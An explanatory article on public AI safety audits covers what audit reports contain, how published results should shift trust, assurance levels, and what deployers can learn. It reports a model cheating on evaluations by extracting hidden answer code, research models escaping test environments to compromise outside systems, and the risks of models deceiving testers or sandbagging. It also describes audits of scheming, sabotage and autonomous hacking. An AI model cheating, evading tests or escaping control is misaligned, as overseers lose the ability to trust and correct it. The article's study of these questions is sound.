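# Public AI Safety Audits: What Published Results Can and Cannot Do for Trust in Deployment

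## What a public AI safety audit is

A public AI safety audit is an examination of an AI system, or of the company that builds it, by an outside body that publishes its findings. Most people who have to decide whether to rely on an AI system cannot inspect it themselves, but they can read the company's own account or an outsider's findings. People already rely on similar checks in other fields, such as when accountants examine company books or laboratories test electrical goods. In AI the practice is only a few years old, and its rules are still unsettled.

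A public AI safety audit is an examination of an AI company's model or practice by someone outside the company. The report identifies the model or practice examined and the claim or standard it had to meet. Anyone can read the conclusion, whether or not the company likes it.

People in the field use "evaluation", "assessment" and "audit" almost interchangeably. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) defines them separately, along with "verification". Verification means checking whether a particular claim is true, such as how much computing power a company used in training. Evaluation means measuring or characterising a model or the organisation that runs it. An assessment includes verification, evaluation or both. An audit is a systematic assessment by a qualified party, done to assure others that a claim is accurate or that a company meets a standard. For example,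 a test of whether a model can write malware is an evaluation. It can become evidence in an audit when an outsider uses it to judge a stated claim, such as that the model's safeguards stop criminals from getting help with malware.

### What an audit is not

Developers usually release a model with a system card, a document that describes the tests they ran and the safeguards they added. Because the developer writes it, a system card has no outside examiner, even when outsiders contributed. According to OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025), the company asked a panel of experts to test GPT-5 on biological scenarios they devised and to score how much the model would help a novice. OpenAI then reported the exercise in the system card. Brundage and colleagues found that some cards do not name the outside evaluators, so readers don't know whom to ask about the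 tests.

A benchmark score is a single number from a fixed set of tasks, and without an explanation it can hide most of what matters. In June 2026 METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates advanced models, reported on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. It tried to measure the model's "time horizon", the length of software task, in skilled-human time, that a model completes half the time. The model cheated a great deal, in one case by extracting hidden source code that contained the expected answer. The time horizon was about 11 hours when METR counted cheating as failure, more than 270 hours when it counted cheating as success, and 71 hours (confidence interval 13 to 11,400) when it discarded the cheating attempts. METR did not endorse any of these figures. It judged that the model was not far beyond the state of the art based on other scores that OpenAI had shared and on the long-run trend.

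In red-teaming, a developer hires or invites people to attack its model or safeguards and gets a list of the vulnerabilities they find. An auditor can use that list as evidence. METR did this in the spring of 2026, when its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* drew on a red-teaming exercise inside Anthropic that an Anthropic employee had started separately. The same project also included confidential assessments, since METR wrote private reports for the four participating companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI) before writing a public one. The private reports may well have been more informative, but nobody outside could act on them.

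In certification, a product either receives a mark or doesn't. The standard example is Underwriters Laboratories, which tests consumer goods. Manufacturers pay for its certification in markets where buyers avoid uncertified goods. An audit report can instead give a mixed verdict and explain the reasons for it, as most published reports on frontier AI do.

### Who knows what

Four parties have a stake in an audit. The developer trains the model and knows by far the most about it, including how it was trained, which versions were never released, and what incidents its own staff encountered. It cannot simply publish all this. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) explains that some of the information would help malicious actors and some, such as details of computing power and training, is commercially sensitive. A developer also has blind spots. Brundage and colleagues point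 to groupthink, commercial pressure on safety teams to sign off early, and the difficulty of foreseeing harms that occur when other people use the model.

A published audit gives deployers and the public some of what the developer knows about a model, checked by someone else. The auditor knows how tests go wrong and, after working with several developers, can compare their habits in a way no single developer can. But it knows only what each company has shown it. The deployer, such as a hospital or bank that uses the model, understands its own patients or customers, the software around the model and the consequences of a mistake. It rarely learns anything about the model that is not already public. Members of the public know the least about how the system works, though they are often the first to learn of a failure because it affects them directly.

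The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of leading AI developers, gives three reasons for developers to allow outside assessments: confirmation, robustness and supplementation.

In confirmation, the assessor checks the developer's own work. The assessor may rerun the same tests with the same prompts and scoring, usually where a result was surprising or close to a danger threshold. The assessor may also ask whether a test measures the right thing. A quiz about pathogens, for example, might measure the ability to build a weapon or only knowledge of microbiology. Or the assessor may look for weak steps in the whole argument from test results to the conclusion that the model is safe. Each approach can miss problems. A reviewer who reads only the design of a test will miss an error in how the developer ran it, and a reviewer who reads only documents learns how the safeguards should work, which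 may differ from how they do work.

OpenAI used confirmation for gpt-oss, a model whose weights (the numbers that make it up) it released for anyone to copy and modify. The worry was that someone might retrain the model for biological or cyber attacks. OpenAI had simulated this in experiments too large for most outside groups to repeat, so it asked assessors to spend several weeks reviewing its methods and results. It changed the final procedure in response to their recommendations, and recorded which ones it adopted and why it rejected the rest.

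Robustness means that the assessor tests the safety conclusion with different methods, including attempts to break the safeguards. Supplementation means that the assessor provides expertise or labor that the developer is short of. The Forum concedes that supplementation is less about judging safety claims. It is closer to helping with the developer's own testing than to an audit. Brundage and colleagues add some benefits to the developer that are more practical than those on the Forum's list: winning over hesitant business customers and government agencies, and having evidence to produce in court.

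### The parts of a report

There is no standard form, but most reports contain much the same parts.

Ideally, a report opens with the claim it examines. METR (2025) reviewed a document in which Anthropic argued that the risk of sabotage from its Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 models was "very low but not negligible", a claim that a reviewer can agree or disagree with. Such claims are scarce. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, objects that AI companies do not make structured, standardised claims that anyone could cleanly verify or falsify, and that talk of "auditing" is premature. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) proposes a remedy in which evaluators verify or falsify developers' safety claims, but it depends on developers agreeing to make them. When there is no claim, the auditor has to frame the question. In its spring report on four companies,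 for example, METR asked whether AI agents working inside them had the means, motive and opportunity to start running on their own without human knowledge or permission.

An audit also identifies the system and version tested, because a developer may change a model right up to release and afterwards. For GPT-5.6 Sol, METR reported testing both the final checkpoint, meaning the saved version at the end of training, and a "railfree" version. For OpenAI's later GPT-6 Astra, Apollo Research reported testing a "near-final version", so readers can tell that customers received a slightly different one.

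The note on access describes how much the auditor could see, which can differ enormously between reports that look alike. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) state that they worked solely from Anthropic's internal version of its report, and they call their review "relatively lightweight". Two weeks later METR published a study of how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the equivalent of two and a half full-time METR staff spent eleven weeks at the company for that study, held about fifteen interviews and went through internal data on computing power, headcount and AI use. Although both documents carry METR's name and concern Anthropic, they do not deserve equal weight.

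An audit's methods may be tests on the model, interviews, or a close reading of the developer's argument, and a useful report gives enough detail for a reader to see what could have gone wrong. The findings may be critical of the developer. When METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's February 2026 case on the risks of automated research, it did not think the evidence adequately supported the conclusion. It objected partly to Anthropic's reliance on a staff survey, because the sample was small, the questions were coarse, and earlier METR research had shown how hard it is to get well-calibrated answers to such surveys. Findings can also be mixed, so a headline that reports only one part may be true but incomplete. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), which dealt with the August edition, METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the July models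 was low but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold.

An auditor should then state the limits of the work. In its evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol, METR warned readers not to treat the work as robust formal oversight, because OpenAI had the legal right to block conclusions based on non-public information.

The last part of an audit is the redaction statement, though METR prints it at the top. It covers who could remove material, whether anyone did, and whether the conclusions depended on what was removed. Jurkovic and colleagues reported that Anthropic could have vetoed their review and had removed nothing. METR had deeper access during its eleven-week stay, but Anthropic removed more from the resulting report. *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) opens by disclosing that Anthropic redacted most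 of the evidence METR had found most informative.

### Auditing a model and auditing a company

METR's report on GPT-5.6 Sol concerns one model. METR described its spring report on four companies as "entity-based rather than model-specific". That report covered 16 February to 16 March 2026 and included how each company used and monitored AI internally. Whether an audit examines a model or a company affects what the auditor can find. Tests on a model can show that it will help with an attack if the safeguards fail, but not whether anybody reads the monitoring system's alerts or whether a worried engineer can hold up a release.

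Brundage and colleagues argue firmly that an audit should examine the company as a whole. They define frontier AI auditing as outsiders rigorously checking a developer's safety and security claims and assessing its systems and practices against relevant standards. Both tasks require deep but secure access to information that the developer does not publish. ("Frontier" here means general-purpose AI no more than a year behind the best.) They argue that risk arises from software, hardware and governance acting together, and that a model can do harm even if the company never releases it. They therefore call it an "abstraction error" to draw a conclusion about the whole from one component. In September 2026, more than a hundred researchers and heads of organisations took a similar position in AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026). They asked that evaluators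 examine training, deployment and oversight practices and serious incidents as well as the models.

This is a demanding definition, and its proponents accept that nothing fully met it at the end of 2025, though they counted METR's sabotage review among the first audits at the lowest of their four levels of assurance. Several of the paper's many co-authors work for organisations that carry out such assessments, though that does not make its argument wrong. The definition also excludes some useful work. METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* lists METR evaluations of the Chinese models DeepSeek and Qwen, marked "No company involvement". These evaluations have an outside examiner, a named object and a published result, so they count as public audits in the broad sense, even though METR had no privileged access.

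### Who publishes audits, and how the work has changed

Five bodies produce most of the relevant reports. METR describes its purpose as informing the public about the risks and capabilities of advanced AI, and it takes no payment for its risk assessments. Apollo Research looks for scheming, in which a model covertly works against its developer in pursuit of goals nobody intended. Transluce, a nonprofit laboratory, builds tools for examining how models behave and publishes what it finds with them. SecureBio specialises in biological risk, and its Virology Capabilities Test was among the outside tests of GPT-5. The UK AI Security Institute is the only government body of the five. In *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, its researchers Souly, Kirk and colleagues (2026) tested whether four models would sabotage safety research while working as research assistants in a simulated AI company.

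Until recently, outside evaluators' work on unreleased models was mostly brief and late. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) describes how they often received the final version shortly before the public did. For GPT-6 Astra, in September 2026, Apollo had three days. Apollo argues that some of the worst dangers may arise while a company is using a model internally, long before release, and that much depends on the procedures around the model, which no test of the finished product reveals. That month, after a run of incidents with misbehaving models, frontier AI companies promised outside evaluators access to training, testing and deployment close to an employee's. METR's team had already been at Anthropic since 12 August. On 16 November, OpenAI signed agreements with four assessors. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations*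 (2026) describes one of them, under which six Apollo staff are to work inside OpenAI for four months, looking for signs that models subvert attempts to align or control them. The terms differ between contracts. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) welcomes the agreements but argues that OpenAI's fall short of the employee-level access that its chief executive, Sam Altman, had pledged two months earlier.

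## How a published audit could justify trust

An auditor with employee-level access can learn a great deal about a model. The public benefits from this only if the published report leads people to rely on trustworthy models and avoid untrustworthy ones, not if it just makes them feel better about AI.

### Trust and trustworthiness

Trust is an attitude, while trustworthiness is a quality of a person or organisation. One often occurs without the other. In her 2009 lecture *What makes a Good Auditor?*, the philosopher Onora O'Neill cites the investors who entrusted billions to the fraudster Bernard Madoff, and the parents who refused the MMR vaccine and so exposed their children to measles. Urging everyone to trust more would have helped those parents, but it would also have led more investors to lose their money to Madoff.

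O'Neill therefore rejects the common view that auditors exist to increase trust. In *What would it really take to 'rebuild trust'?*, she states her own aim as "intelligently placed and intelligently refused trust". An audit serves that aim if it shows who is trustworthy and who isn't.

Trust is easy to measure because pollsters can ask people about it. A 2007 poll found that 90% of Britons generally trusted doctors to tell the truth and 18% trusted journalists. But this doesn't help a patient decide whether to believe a particular doctor. Trustworthiness is much harder to measure because untrustworthy people have to hide that they are untrustworthy. As O'Neill points out, nobody can infer trustworthiness from other people's trust, since 50,000 buyers of a biscuit can all be wrong. The number of people who use an AI model is equally poor evidence that it is safe.

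O'Neill (2002), in *Without Trust We Cannot Stand*, doubts that a company can earn trust by publishing more about itself. She argues that deception is the main threat to trust, and that openness removes only secrecy. People may write blandly or evasively when they know the public will read their work, and large amounts of unsorted information confuse readers unless someone they already trust sorts it for them. In her view, people place trust well when they can trace a claim to its source, ask questions about it and check it.

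An auditor does that checking for people who cannot do it themselves, but then they have to trust the auditor. O'Neill accepts that the old question of who will guard the guardians has no complete answer. She also argues from polls that reported trust fell while audit and transparency expanded. This is the weakest part of her case, because trust could have fallen for other reasons and she thinks polls are poor evidence of whom people trust. Her argument about deception doesn't depend on the polls.

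### Calibrated trust

In *Trust in automation*, Lee and See reviewed research on why people rely on automated systems too much or too little. They found that trust guides people's decisions when a system is too complex to understand fully, as frontier AI models are for almost everyone who uses them.

Trust is calibrated when its strength matches the evidence that the system deserves it. Researchers often set a stricter standard, that trust must match how trustworthy the system actually is. *To Trust or Distrust Trust Measures* (2024) uses the stricter standard and explains that people with too much trust misuse a system, while people with too little leave a good one unused. A hospital or bank cannot observe a model's trustworthiness directly, so the best it can do is match its trust to the evidence.

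People can trust a safe system for bad reasons. *Formalizing Trust in Artificial Intelligence* (2020) calls trust "warranted" only if a change in the system's trustworthiness could change the trust. Suppose a hospital buys a model because a neighbouring hospital did. It would have bought an unsafe model just as readily, so its trust is unwarranted even if the model turns out to be safe. Likewise, if an unsafe model would have received the same favourable audit report, the report gives nobody a reason to trust the model.

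Trusting weak evidence too much can be worse than having no evidence. *One AI Signal, Many Human Judgments* (2026) models how people judge online information when an AI system labels its credibility. When people overrated a weak AI, the group reached the right answer less often than with no AI, whereas underrating a strong one only wasted its information. The model covers credibility labels rather than audits, and in it people also follow one another's choices, which spreads mistakes. Buyers of AI systems may well follow one another too, in which case a superficial audit with an impressive name could leave them worse off than no audit.

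### The case for publishing

Publishing an audit should inform people deciding whether to use a model, push the developer to be more careful, and let others check the auditor's work.

Without a public report, each buyer has to either examine the model or take the developer's word. Brundage and colleagues expect shared audits to help most where an organisation has little AI expertise. But readers have to be able to use the evidence. O'Neill gives the example of medical consent forms, which protect doctors from liability but are often incomprehensible to the patients who sign them. A highly technical audit could be just as incomprehensible to the public, even if every figure in it were correct.

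A developer that expects an outsider to publish audit results has a reason to fix problems first. Financial audits work partly this way, since managers know there will be consequences if auditors state reservations about the accounts. Some of the benefit doesn't require publication. Brundage and colleagues cite tests by the UK AI Security Institute and its American counterpart that found safety problems in unreleased models, which the developers then fixed. Publication also lets customers and competitors react to the results. Without it, a careless developer can make the same claims as a careful one while spending less on safety work.

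Pressure can also distort behaviour. O'Neill observes that when Britain ranked schools by exam results, schools had a reason to choose the exam board with the easier papers. An AI developer could likewise train a model to pass an auditor's tests without making it safer. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* (2026) warns that a badly designed system of outside assessment could protect AI companies more than it protects people.

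Checking the auditor is especially important in AI because the field has no agreed auditing methods. In September 2026, Krywko reported in *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* that no standard exists for a rigorous audit. If auditors publish their methods, other specialists can look for mistakes. Readers who cannot follow the technical argument can at least see whether specialists dispute it.

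These benefits depend on valid tests, an independent auditor, complete reporting, enough unredacted evidence to support the conclusions, and results that others can reproduce.

If the tests aren't valid, they can miss the danger altogether. Apollo Research (2026) warns that a deceptive model that can recognise a test might behave well during the test and differently once people use it. If the auditor isn't independent, it may see a danger and play it down, perhaps because it hopes for more work or continued access. If the reporting is incomplete, an auditor can mislead readers with true statements by leaving out the tests that went badly. If redaction removes the evidence for a conclusion, readers have only the auditor's word for it. (Removing the recipe for a pathogen does no such damage if the test results stay in.)

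Mistakes are likely to survive if nobody can reproduce an audit's results. The same problem affects what developers disclose about themselves. In 2026 OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta each revealed that research models had got out of their test environments and compromised other organisations' systems. Holz, in *Who checks what AI can do?*, credits the companies for reporting this but points out that no outsider could have discovered or verified it.

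Validity matters most because the other four conditions can't make up for a lack of it. An independent auditor could run an invalid test and report all the results without redaction, and other laboratories could then reproduce the same wrong answer. The other conditions can sometimes make up for one another. For example, it may be reasonable to accept a result that nobody has repeated if an independent auditor with a good record explains its method in detail.

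### How much a clean report is worth

In the laboratory, researchers can test whether people's trust is calibrated. According to *Trust Hinders Bidirectional Human-AI Alignment* (2026), they typically make an AI tool more or less trustworthy and measure how much people rely on it. Nobody can do this with a frontier AI company. Instead, a reader has to consider how likely the report would have been if the system were safe, and how likely if it were not. Bayes' rule then gives the effect on the reader's confidence:

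posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

The prior odds are the odds, before anyone reads the report, that the system is safe, and the posterior odds are the odds afterwards. A clean report is one that finds no serious problem. Its likelihood ratio is the probability of a clean report if the system is safe, divided by the probability of a clean report if the system is unsafe.

Suppose a safe system gets a clean report 90% of the time and an unsafe system gets one 30% of the time. The likelihood ratio is 90/30, or 3. A reader who thinks the system is equally likely to be safe or unsafe starts with odds of 1 to 1. A clean report raises those odds to 3 to 1, which is a 75% probability that the system is safe.

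Counting gives the same result. Out of 200 systems, half of them safe, 90 of the safe ones and 30 of the unsafe ones get clean reports. So 90 of the 120 clean reports (75%) belong to safe systems.

The gain shrinks as unsafe systems become more likely to pass. In every row of this table, safe systems get a clean report 90% of the time. The last two columns give the probability that a system with a clean report is safe, for a reader who started at 50% and one who started at 10%.

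| Unsafe systems that get a clean report | Likelihood ratio | Reader who started at 50% | Reader who started at 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 9 | 90% | 50% |
| 30% | 3 | 75% | 25% |
| 60% | 1.5 | 60% | 14% |
| 80% | 1.125 | 53% | 11% |
| 90% | 1 | 50% | 10% |

In the bottom row, safe and unsafe systems pass equally often, so a clean report doesn't help tell them apart. The same is true of a strict audit that only 30% of systems pass, if safe and unsafe systems pass it at the same rate. *Formalizing Trust in Artificial Intelligence* would call trust based on either audit unwarranted, even if the system happened to be safe.

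Catching more unsafe systems usually improves an audit more than passing more safe ones. If an audit passes 90% of safe systems and 30% of unsafe ones, the ratio of the two rates is 3. Passing every safe system would raise the ratio only to 3.3, while cutting the pass rate for unsafe systems to 10% would raise it to 9. A developer's announcement that its model passed an audit therefore means little unless readers have some idea how often a dangerous model would have failed. An auditor who can choose which results to publish lowers the ratio, because more unsafe systems then get clean reports.

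Bad reports are informative too. In the original example, 10% of safe systems and 70% of unsafe ones fail to get a clean report. A reader who was 50% confident that a system was safe should drop to 12.5% after seeing such a report. Across all 200 systems, the reader's average confidence stays at 50%, since 120 systems are now at 75% and 80 are at 12.5%. So people who interpret an audit correctly will trust some AI systems more and others less, as O'Neill recommends, but their trust will not rise on average.

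A second clean report helps only if it could have caught what the first one missed. If two audits each have a likelihood ratio of 3 and their errors are unrelated, the ratios multiply to 9, and a reader who was 50% confident that the system is safe becomes 90% confident. If both auditors used the same flawed test, the second report adds almost no evidence. O'Neill similarly points out that reading more copies of the same newspaper doesn't make a story more credible.

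These percentages are only illustrative, because AI auditing is too new to have a record from which to estimate real ones. A model might also be safe for summarising letters but unsafe for running a laboratory, so each claim in a report needs its own ratio, which may be high for one danger and close to 1 for another.

### Why transparency is not enough

Brundage and colleagues raise the most serious objection to relying on publication. They argue that transparency alone cannot produce well-calibrated trust in frontier AI, because much of the important evidence is legitimately confidential and requires expertise to interpret. They also think outsiders are right to be sceptical when companies check their own work.

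They expect this problem to get worse. Tests of public products will miss dangerous systems that developers keep for internal use or for selected customers. As criminals and governments misuse AI, developers may publish less about its risks and safeguards, and some already withhold details of how a model might help with chemical or biological weapons. Systems are also becoming more complex, which makes it harder to tell from an answer how the system produced it. More capable models may also deceive people or deliberately do badly on tests.

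Readers also need expertise, which more disclosure would not give them. Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who says he has audited about 30 AI companies, told Krywko that giving an auditor a million documents has the same effect as giving no access. He argues that auditors mainly need people to talk to. If a professional auditor can't make sense of the documents without that help, a hospital manager is unlikely to.

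The objection is convincing when applied to the idea that companies can earn trust by publishing everything about themselves. It is weaker against published audits, because the auditor can see confidential material and has the expertise to interpret it. But readers are still limited in what they can check. Brundage and colleagues would give the full report to the company's board, its executives and sometimes regulators, while the public would get a standardised summary of the audit's scope, conclusions and depth.

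### Four levels of assurance

Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels to describe how deep an audit goes. At higher levels, the auditor relies less on what the company says and checks more for itself, first to catch mistakes and eventually to catch deliberate deception. Financial auditors make a similar distinction between "limited" and "reasonable" assurance. The costs below are Brundage and colleagues' rough estimates.

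| Level | Time and cost | What the auditor does | What a reader must still assume |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1: limited | Weeks to a few months; $300,000 to $600,000 | Tests several versions of one system from outside, with safety filters on and off; reads some internal documents and interviews key staff | The company's statements are true, staff do what the documents describe, there are no hidden systems, and standard tests bring out the model's full ability |
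| 2: moderate | Months; $1 million or more | Sees some of the system's inner workings; repeats a sample of the company's tests; interviews staff in several departments; checks that customers get the model it tested | The samples are typical of the rest, and the company is not actively deceiving the auditor |
| 3: high | Several years; several million dollars a year | Has full access to all models and the authority to examine anything; monitors training and use continuously | The monitoring works, the hardware is sound, and at least one auditor is honest and competent |
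| 4: very high | Continuous; several million dollars a year | Adds tamper-evident records, hardware checks, surprise inspections and several teams that work independently | Nobody has a completely new way to evade the checks or an unknown way to break well-studied cryptography |

Audits at levels 1 and 2 support different conclusions. After three weeks at level 1, an auditor might report finding no evidence that a system can reliably help with new kinds of cyberattack, but could easily have missed an ability that takes unusual skill to bring out. At level 2, an auditor might report that it repeated the company's own tests and confirmed that staff followed the release procedure. This auditor should catch carelessness and cherry-picked results, but could still miss a secret training run.

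These assumptions affect the likelihood ratio. At level 1, a company that hides a dangerous system and a company that has none are about equally likely to get a clean report, so the ratio for that danger is close to 1, even if the tests of the audited system were excellent.

Level 3 would catch most concealment, but it would not satisfy a very sceptical reader when the stakes are very high. Level 4 is for cases where people must assume that a well-funded company or country will try to cheat. Brundage and colleagues give the example of a possible agreement between the United States and China on basic AI safety standards.

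Most of this was still a plan when they wrote in January 2026. They considered level 1 achievable and expected level 2 to be possible by the middle of the year. They thought level 3 might be ready in early 2027 and level 4 in late 2027, if serious investment began soon. They recommended level 1 as a minimum for all frontier AI and level 2 as a near-term goal for the leading companies. Later in 2026, METR spent eleven weeks inside Anthropic. This work had the length and staff interviews of a level 2 audit, but it examined the pace of AI research, not whether the company's safeguards worked.

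### Can a level replace the evidence?

If the public cannot see or understand most of the evidence, publishing only the conclusion and the level might seem enough. People often make decisions in this indirect way. O'Neill gives the example of shoppers who know little about computers but can judge the specification, the brand and the guarantee. She considers such methods fallible but not stupid.

*Designing for Responsible Trust in AI Systems* (2022) proposes judging such signals by whether they reflect how trustworthy the system is, lead people to the right amount of trust, and are unlikely to be used deceptively. An assurance level has trouble meeting each of these criteria.

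A level describes the audit, not the system. An auditor could very confidently conclude at level 3 that a company's safeguards are terrible, but a buyer who sees "level 3" in an advertisement may take it as a grade for the product. *Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems* (2026) proposes a rating that does grade the system. It also has four steps, but the lowest means that the auditor didn't get enough access to judge, and the next means that access was adequate but the system fell short of basic industry expectations. Each stage of the system's development and use gets a rating, and the lowest becomes the overall rating, so a good result at one stage cannot hide a bad one at another. This rating is harder to mistake for praise, but a reader still can't tell from it what the auditor tested or how.

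Simple ratings also hide assumptions. O'Neill's example is the school league table that counts exam passes and so treats all subjects as equally hard. An assurance level similarly combines time, access, interviews and tests. It isn't obvious how to rate an audit whose auditors had deep access to a model but interviewed nobody who could delay its release. Two audits at the same level could have very different gaps, and a hospital might care about only one of them. Readers also can't tell from the level how old an audit is. Brundage and colleagues warn that level 1 conclusions go out of date quickly, and they want any certification to lapse when the system changes significantly.

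The risk of deceptive use depends on who awards the level. At present an auditor would have to award it to itself, and nobody is responsible for checking. Brundage and colleagues propose accrediting auditors and creating an independent body to inspect their work. They also suggest having a second auditor with the same access repeat an audit to see whether it reaches the same conclusion. If such checks became routine and the results were good, readers would have reason to accept a level without seeing most of the evidence behind it.

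Until then, a level can help readers interpret the evidence but cannot replace it. Auditors with deep access can still publish detailed results. GovAI's *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) recommends that evaluators work inside developers continuously and publish detailed reports at least every three months. If readers know what the auditor examined, how it tested the system and what it could not see, they can judge whether the level is deserved and whether the remaining assumptions are acceptable for a given use.

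## What deployers can learn from a published audit

A deployer has to decide whether to use a particular model for a particular task with particular safeguards, not whether the model is safe in general. The answer can vary within one organisation. A bank might reasonably use a model to summarise meeting notes, let it answer customers only if an employee checks the replies, and not use it to approve loans. An audit report is useful to the bank if it could change one of those decisions.

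According to *What information should AI evaluators share?*, guidance from Canada's innovation department (ISED), evaluators should at least state a test's purpose, the uses its results apply to, the method, the system's version and settings, the uncertainties and any conflicts of interest. A deployer can check a published audit for each of these items.

| What the deployer needs to know | Where to look in the report | What it will probably still have to find out |
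|---|---|---|
| Is this the model on sale? | Version and dates of the tests | What the developer changed afterwards |
| Did the tests use the safeguards we will have? | Configuration; note on access | How the model behaves with our settings |
| Does it do our task well enough? | Findings on ability, if the test tasks resemble ours | Its error rate on our own work |
| Could our users misuse it? | Findings on misuse and safeguards | Who our users are and what they might try |
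| Could it leak data, or obey instructions hidden in a document? | Findings on security; in a company audit, findings on data handling | What our own connections expose |
| Could it ignore instructions or hide its mistakes? | Findings on sabotage, cheating and deception | How much damage it could do with the permissions we give it |
| How certain are the results? | Number of runs, error ranges, stated limits | Whether that is certain enough for our purpose |
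| Whose interests could have shaped the report? | Funding, conflicts of interest, redaction statement | Whether other auditors agree |
| How long will the results hold? | Dates; any conditions for retesting | When the developer next changes the system |
| Who pays if something goes wrong? | Nowhere | What our contract, insurer and lawyers say |

### The version and its configuration

Developers often keep changing a model until its release, and outside auditors usually test it before then. SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) gives the dates for one such audit. SecureBio got access to OpenAI's model on 26 October and sent preliminary findings four days later. OpenAI supplied updated launch candidates on 6 November, SecureBio delivered its final report on 13 November, and the model went on sale on 17 November.

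SecureBio tested several variants built on the same underlying checkpoint but with different safeguards. In one test, it asked them for help evading the checks that DNA synthesis companies use to catch dangerous orders. A "railfree" variant, with neither trained-in biological safeguards nor separate filters, refused none of the requests. A variant with only the filters off refused 2.1%. Every variant with the full safeguards of the public product refused 100%. After SecureBio reported the 2.1% figure, OpenAI provided an updated variant that refused every request even with the filters off.

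Anyone who saw only one of these numbers could conclude either that GPT-6.2 Astra nearly always helps with such requests or that it never does. The 100% figure is the relevant one for most businesses, because they will buy the model with its filters on. But SecureBio points out that a developer may turn filters off for trusted customers. A biotechnology company with unfiltered access would depend on the trained-in refusals, so it should care a great deal whether it has the early or the updated variant.

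The deployer then changes the system again. A bank, for example, writes its own instructions for the model, connects it to customer records and perhaps lets it send emails or edit code, none of which the auditor tested. A wrong answer that would be harmless in a chat window could become a wrong payment once the model can move money. Fathom's *Who Evaluates the Evaluators?*, based on interviews with people who test AI systems, similarly notes that one model can handle customer service, clinical recommendations or financial underwriting, and can fail differently in each.

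Audit results also go out of date, because the developer may update the model, its filters or its default settings and keep the same product name. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) has a change log, which a deployer can check for changes since an audit, but someone has to rerun the test to find out whether an outside finding still holds. A bank can protect itself by asking the developer for a fixed version of the model (which also helps anyone trying to repeat the auditor's tests) and by keeping a set of its own tasks with known answers to rerun before each update.

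That set needs to be fairly large. In ISED's example, a model gets 83 out of 100 questions right, which gives a 95% confidence interval of 74% to 89%. If the model scored 87 before an update and 83 after it, the bank has learned almost nothing about whether it got worse. With 1,000 questions and the same 83% score, the interval narrows to roughly 81% to 85%.

### The dangers the auditor looked for

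Many reports on frontier models address whether a model could help cause a catastrophe or escape human control, while deployers more often worry about false statements, leaked customer data and lawsuits. The contents list of OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reflects this mismatch. It has headings for outside evaluations under alignment and monitorability (how easily people can monitor what a model is doing). It has no such headings under health, hallucinations (false statements presented as fact) or prompt injection (instructions that an attacker hides in a web page or document and the model obeys).

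Even a test on the right subject may not measure what a deployer needs to know. An auditor who studies a dangerous ability wants to know the most that a model can do. *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models*, from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, explains that such an auditor may keep adjusting the prompts to reduce refusals. SecureBio likewise left refused answers out of its scores on biological knowledge. This makes sense if the concern is a determined criminal, who would also keep trying. A bank, however, wants to know how the model performs with the prompts that busy employees write on an ordinary day, including its refusals and mistakes. The International Network therefore advises that tests for customer-facing applications should approximate the format, style and difficulty of real use.

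There may be no existing test for specialised uses. Rumman Chowdhury, whose company builds tools for evaluating AI, gave Fathom the example of an agent that decides whether a customer's challenge to an insurance decision is valid. Another client wanted to know whether an AI system in a car would distract the driver. In both cases somebody had to design a new test.

Some findings about loss of control are nevertheless useful to ordinary buyers. For example, METR's finding that GPT-5.6 Sol often cheated matters to a software company that accepts a model's code whenever it passes automated tests, but it matters little to a company that only wants its letters summarised.

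A deployer can't learn from an audit report who will be liable for a failure. According to Fathom, it is almost entirely unresolved whether the developer, the deployer or the evaluator would be liable if a system passed an independent evaluation and later harmed someone. Until courts or legislators settle this, a deployer can't count on a favourable report as a legal defence.

### The Zero Energy report

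The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) tests how well AI models can hack using "cyber ranges", simulated computer networks that a model has to break into by itself. In April 2026, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete a range that imitated a small, weakly defended company. On 1 December, AISI reported in *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) that two OpenAI models had completed a much harder range. Zero Energy had stronger defences, and its builders had not planted a way in.

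The range imitates the network of a company that does sensitive commercial research. Zorz (2026) reports in *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* that each model began on a machine connected to the network but had no login details for the company's systems. AISI gave it only an objective, which was to gain administrative control of the research computers by recovering the encoded password of their main administrator account. The models formed hypotheses about the defences, ran experiments and built their own tools, which AISI had not seen on its earlier ranges.

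Constantin (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*, reports that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 runs and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 that finished. The older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168, and its fastest took 5 hours 18 minutes and cost about $50. Twelve successes don't prove that it always succeeds, since a model with a 78% success rate would still succeed in all 12 runs about 5% of the time. But an attacker whose first attempt failed could try again for about $168.

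AISI disclosed a long list of test conditions. They don't all push the result in the same direction.

| Condition | How it affects what a bank can infer |
|---|---|
| OpenAI's cyber safeguards were off | Overstates what an ordinary OpenAI customer could do; more relevant to an attacker who gets around the safeguards |
| Automatic protection ran, but no person or AI responded to the attack | Overstates the danger to a bank that watches its network closely |
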